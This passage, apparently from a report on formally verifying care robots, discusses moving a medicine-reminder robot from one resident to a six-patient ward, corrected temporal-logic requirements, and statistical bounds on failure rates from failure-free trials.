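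The gaps in existing lists of requirements also matter beyond this case study. Only one of the 448 requirements was about recovering from a failure, and four were about overriding the robot or shutting it down. Safety and risk accounted for 43 of the 164 requirements from manufacturing but only one of the 76 from healthcare. Hospitals are unlikely to need so much less protection. The healthcare requirements came from three sources, which may have focused on other topics, such as how to present information to clinicians and patients.

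A fault found in one robot is relevant to another that shares its cause. Any robot with fixed priorities could postpone a task forever if more urgent tasks kept arriving, as the Care-O-bot could with its fridge warning. BERT 2's failure to detect gentle pulls depends on how its fingers sense force. A robot with a different hand may not have the same fault, but BERT 2's result is a reason to test for it.

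Proofs generalise in the same way. The theorem about the surgical tool covers any number of flat boundaries because no step of the proof depends on the number. None of the Care-O-bot results generalises like this, because the model checkers checked one particular set of rules.

### Moving a home robot to a ward

Suppose the medicine-reminder robot from the safety case has passed its checks in a flat with one resident. Its model satisfies both properties: the robot gives a reminder or calls the carer within 15 minutes, and it gives no reminder once it believes the person has taken the dose. A hospital now puts the robot, with the same software, on a ward with six patients and three nurses.

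The software still has one "dose due" flag and one "taken today" flag. When the first patient takes their tablets, the robot sets "taken today" and clears "dose due", so it reminds none of the other five patients. Both properties still hold because, according to the robot's beliefs, no dose is due.

The formulas therefore have to mention patients. Winikoff gives an example of a formula for issuing the wrong medicine:

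◇( issued(M) ∧ prescribed(M′) ∧ M ≠ M′ )

A designer would check that this never becomes true. It works for a person with one prescription. On the ward, it becomes true when the robot correctly gives one patient a medicine while another has a prescription for something else. (It would also raise a false alarm for a single resident who takes two different medicines.) Winikoff notes that a formula has to match what the robot records, which might include the patient, the day and the time. For the ward, a better requirement is

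□¬( issued(p, m) ∧ ¬prescribed(p, m) )

for every patient p and every medicine m.

Even with the flags corrected, the robot can be late. If each reminder takes four minutes, including the journey to the bed, and all six doses are due at 5 p.m., the robot finishes the third reminder at 5:12 and the fourth at 5:16, one minute past the 15-minute limit. In general, if a reminder takes s minutes and the limit is d minutes, the robot can remind at most d/s patients on time, rounded down, when their doses are due together. Here that is three.

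Luckcuck and colleagues ask whether a property that holds for a swarm of n robots still holds when one more is added. The same question applies to adding patients on this ward, where the property for reminders holds with up to three patients but fails with four.

The property still allows the robot to call a nurse for the other three. A robot that did this every evening would pass the check even though nurses would be doing half of its work. At home, the robot was meant to call the carer only in emergencies.

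The trace-inclusion principle does not extend the home result to the ward, because the ward allows runs in which two doses fall due together, which never happened in the flat. The ward model is also much larger. Four yes-or-no facts about each patient (dose due, dose taken, asleep, off the ward) give 16 combinations for one patient and 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, for six, even without including the nurses.

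The nurses add new behaviour as well as new states. A nurse may give a patient tablets without telling the robot, which then prompts the patient to take a second dose. Two nurses may give the robot conflicting orders. Experts consulted by Mavridou and colleagues stressed that requirements should allow for people's behaviour and attention to vary, instead of assuming that people always comply.

Even if its error rate stayed the same, the sensor that caused about two unnecessary reminders a year in the safety case would cause about eleven a year with six patients.

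| Part of the home study | What to do with it on the ward |
|---|---|
| Translation tool | Keep it, and extend its grammar if the new rules use new phrases |
| Patterns of formula | Keep their form, but add the patient to every fact |
| Known types of fault | Check for them first: could a call bell postpone a reminder forever? |
| Rules and priorities | Rewrite them with the staff and verify them again |
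| Floor plan and travel times | Measure them again |
| Sensor error rates | Measure them again at the bedside |
| Model of the people | Rebuild it for six patients and three nurses |

General knowledge about health needs checking too. Winikoff's method ranks knowledge about care above a particular robot's goals because that knowledge is more general. But his rule about reminding people to drink, though sensible in most homes, could be dangerous for a patient who has to fast before an operation.

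### Clean trials and rare harm

Many of the premises in the table call for measurement, and rare failures are hard to measure. Suppose that a robot fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

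| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 4,500 | 0.067% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A hundred handovers without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of almost 3%. A robot that fails in 2.9% of handovers has about one chance in 19 of completing all hundred successfully. At 20 handovers a day, that robot would fail about four times a week.

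The published figures on the Moscow courier robots' first 4,500 deliveries, made over three months, do not show whether anyone was hurt. If nobody was, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 1,500 deliveries, or about three people hurt every three months at the same workload.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the intended use. A hundred successful handovers by ten volunteers are not a hundred independent tests of how the robot copes with different people. If the robot always failed with a certain kind of person, repeating the handover with the same volunteers would not help detect the problem, and ten volunteers could miss a problem that affects a quarter of the population. If all ten are healthy, the trials may reveal nothing about people with a tremor.

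A good design can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that a patient gets hurt only if the robot misreads a sensor and its force limit also fails. If each part goes through 300 trials without a failure, we can be at least 90% confident that both failure rates are below 1%. If the failures are also independent, they happen together less than once in 10,000 uses. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, though the confidence would then be 95%. Independence is the weak assumption, because a faulty power supply could disable the sensor and the force limit at once.

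A proof can show that, in the model, harm requires both failures. The trials then only have to test the two parts and look for shared causes of failure.

### How much of the research concerns care

Luckcuck and colleagues found 63 relevant papers on the formal verification of autonomous robots from 2007 to 2018. By a generous count, fewer than one in ten concerned care. They used very different methods:

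| Case study | Method |
|---|---|
| Care-O-bot | model checking |
| Control of surgical robots | theorem proving |
| Surgical operations | a constraint solver, with goals drawn from interviews with medical professionals |
| Assisted-living smart home | a requirements language that allows for uncertainty |
| Household robot that sets a table | a structured vocabulary of objects and actions |

Only the Care-O-bot work covers a robot that looks after someone at home. The survey left out detailed models of human behaviour, which its authors considered beyond the formal methods of the time. The Milan group's models of tired patients came later.

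Azaiez and colleagues narrowed 20,764 search results to their 181 papers but have not yet published a breakdown by application, so there is no newer count of papers on care. They found that 75% of the papers used a single formal approach and 17% combined several, up from 13% in the earlier survey. Different search methods may explain part of that increase.

Neither survey reports how often researchers repeated a study or tested a result with older, ill or disabled people. The care studies suggest that both are rare. In the handover, dressing and hospital trials, the robots' partners were software, healthy researchers or volunteers without a relevant disability. The closest thing to a replication is the work on the Care-O-bot, whose rules were modelled repeatedly by teams with some of the same members, who reached conflicting verdicts.

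Other researchers' studies are also hard to repeat. Luckcuck and colleagues noted a lack of shared models, code and realistic case studies, and found that models often work only with the tool they were written for.

### What a single study can settle

Single studies are still worth doing because many of them aim to find design faults, and a fault in one robot is worth fixing whether or not other robots have it. The NuSMV checks of the Care-O-bot and the attempt to prove the surgical algorithm safe both had this aim.

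A single study can also refute a general claim, though no number of supporting cases can prove one. For example, an emergency stop that leaves one person stuck off balance in a half-fitted sleeve is enough to show that emergency stops do not always make a robot safer.

Somebody should first try to reproduce a model's counterexample on the robot or in a realistic simulation, because it may depend on something that never happens, such as a visitor ringing the doorbell forever. A fault found on the physical robot doesn't need this check.

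Simple models may be good enough for much of this work. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a study by Sotiropoulos and others in which a crude simulation of a robot's surroundings reproduced 32 of 33 software faults that had appeared in field tests. Luckcuck's team suggests that crude formal models might work equally well, though reproducing a known fault is easier than finding a new one.
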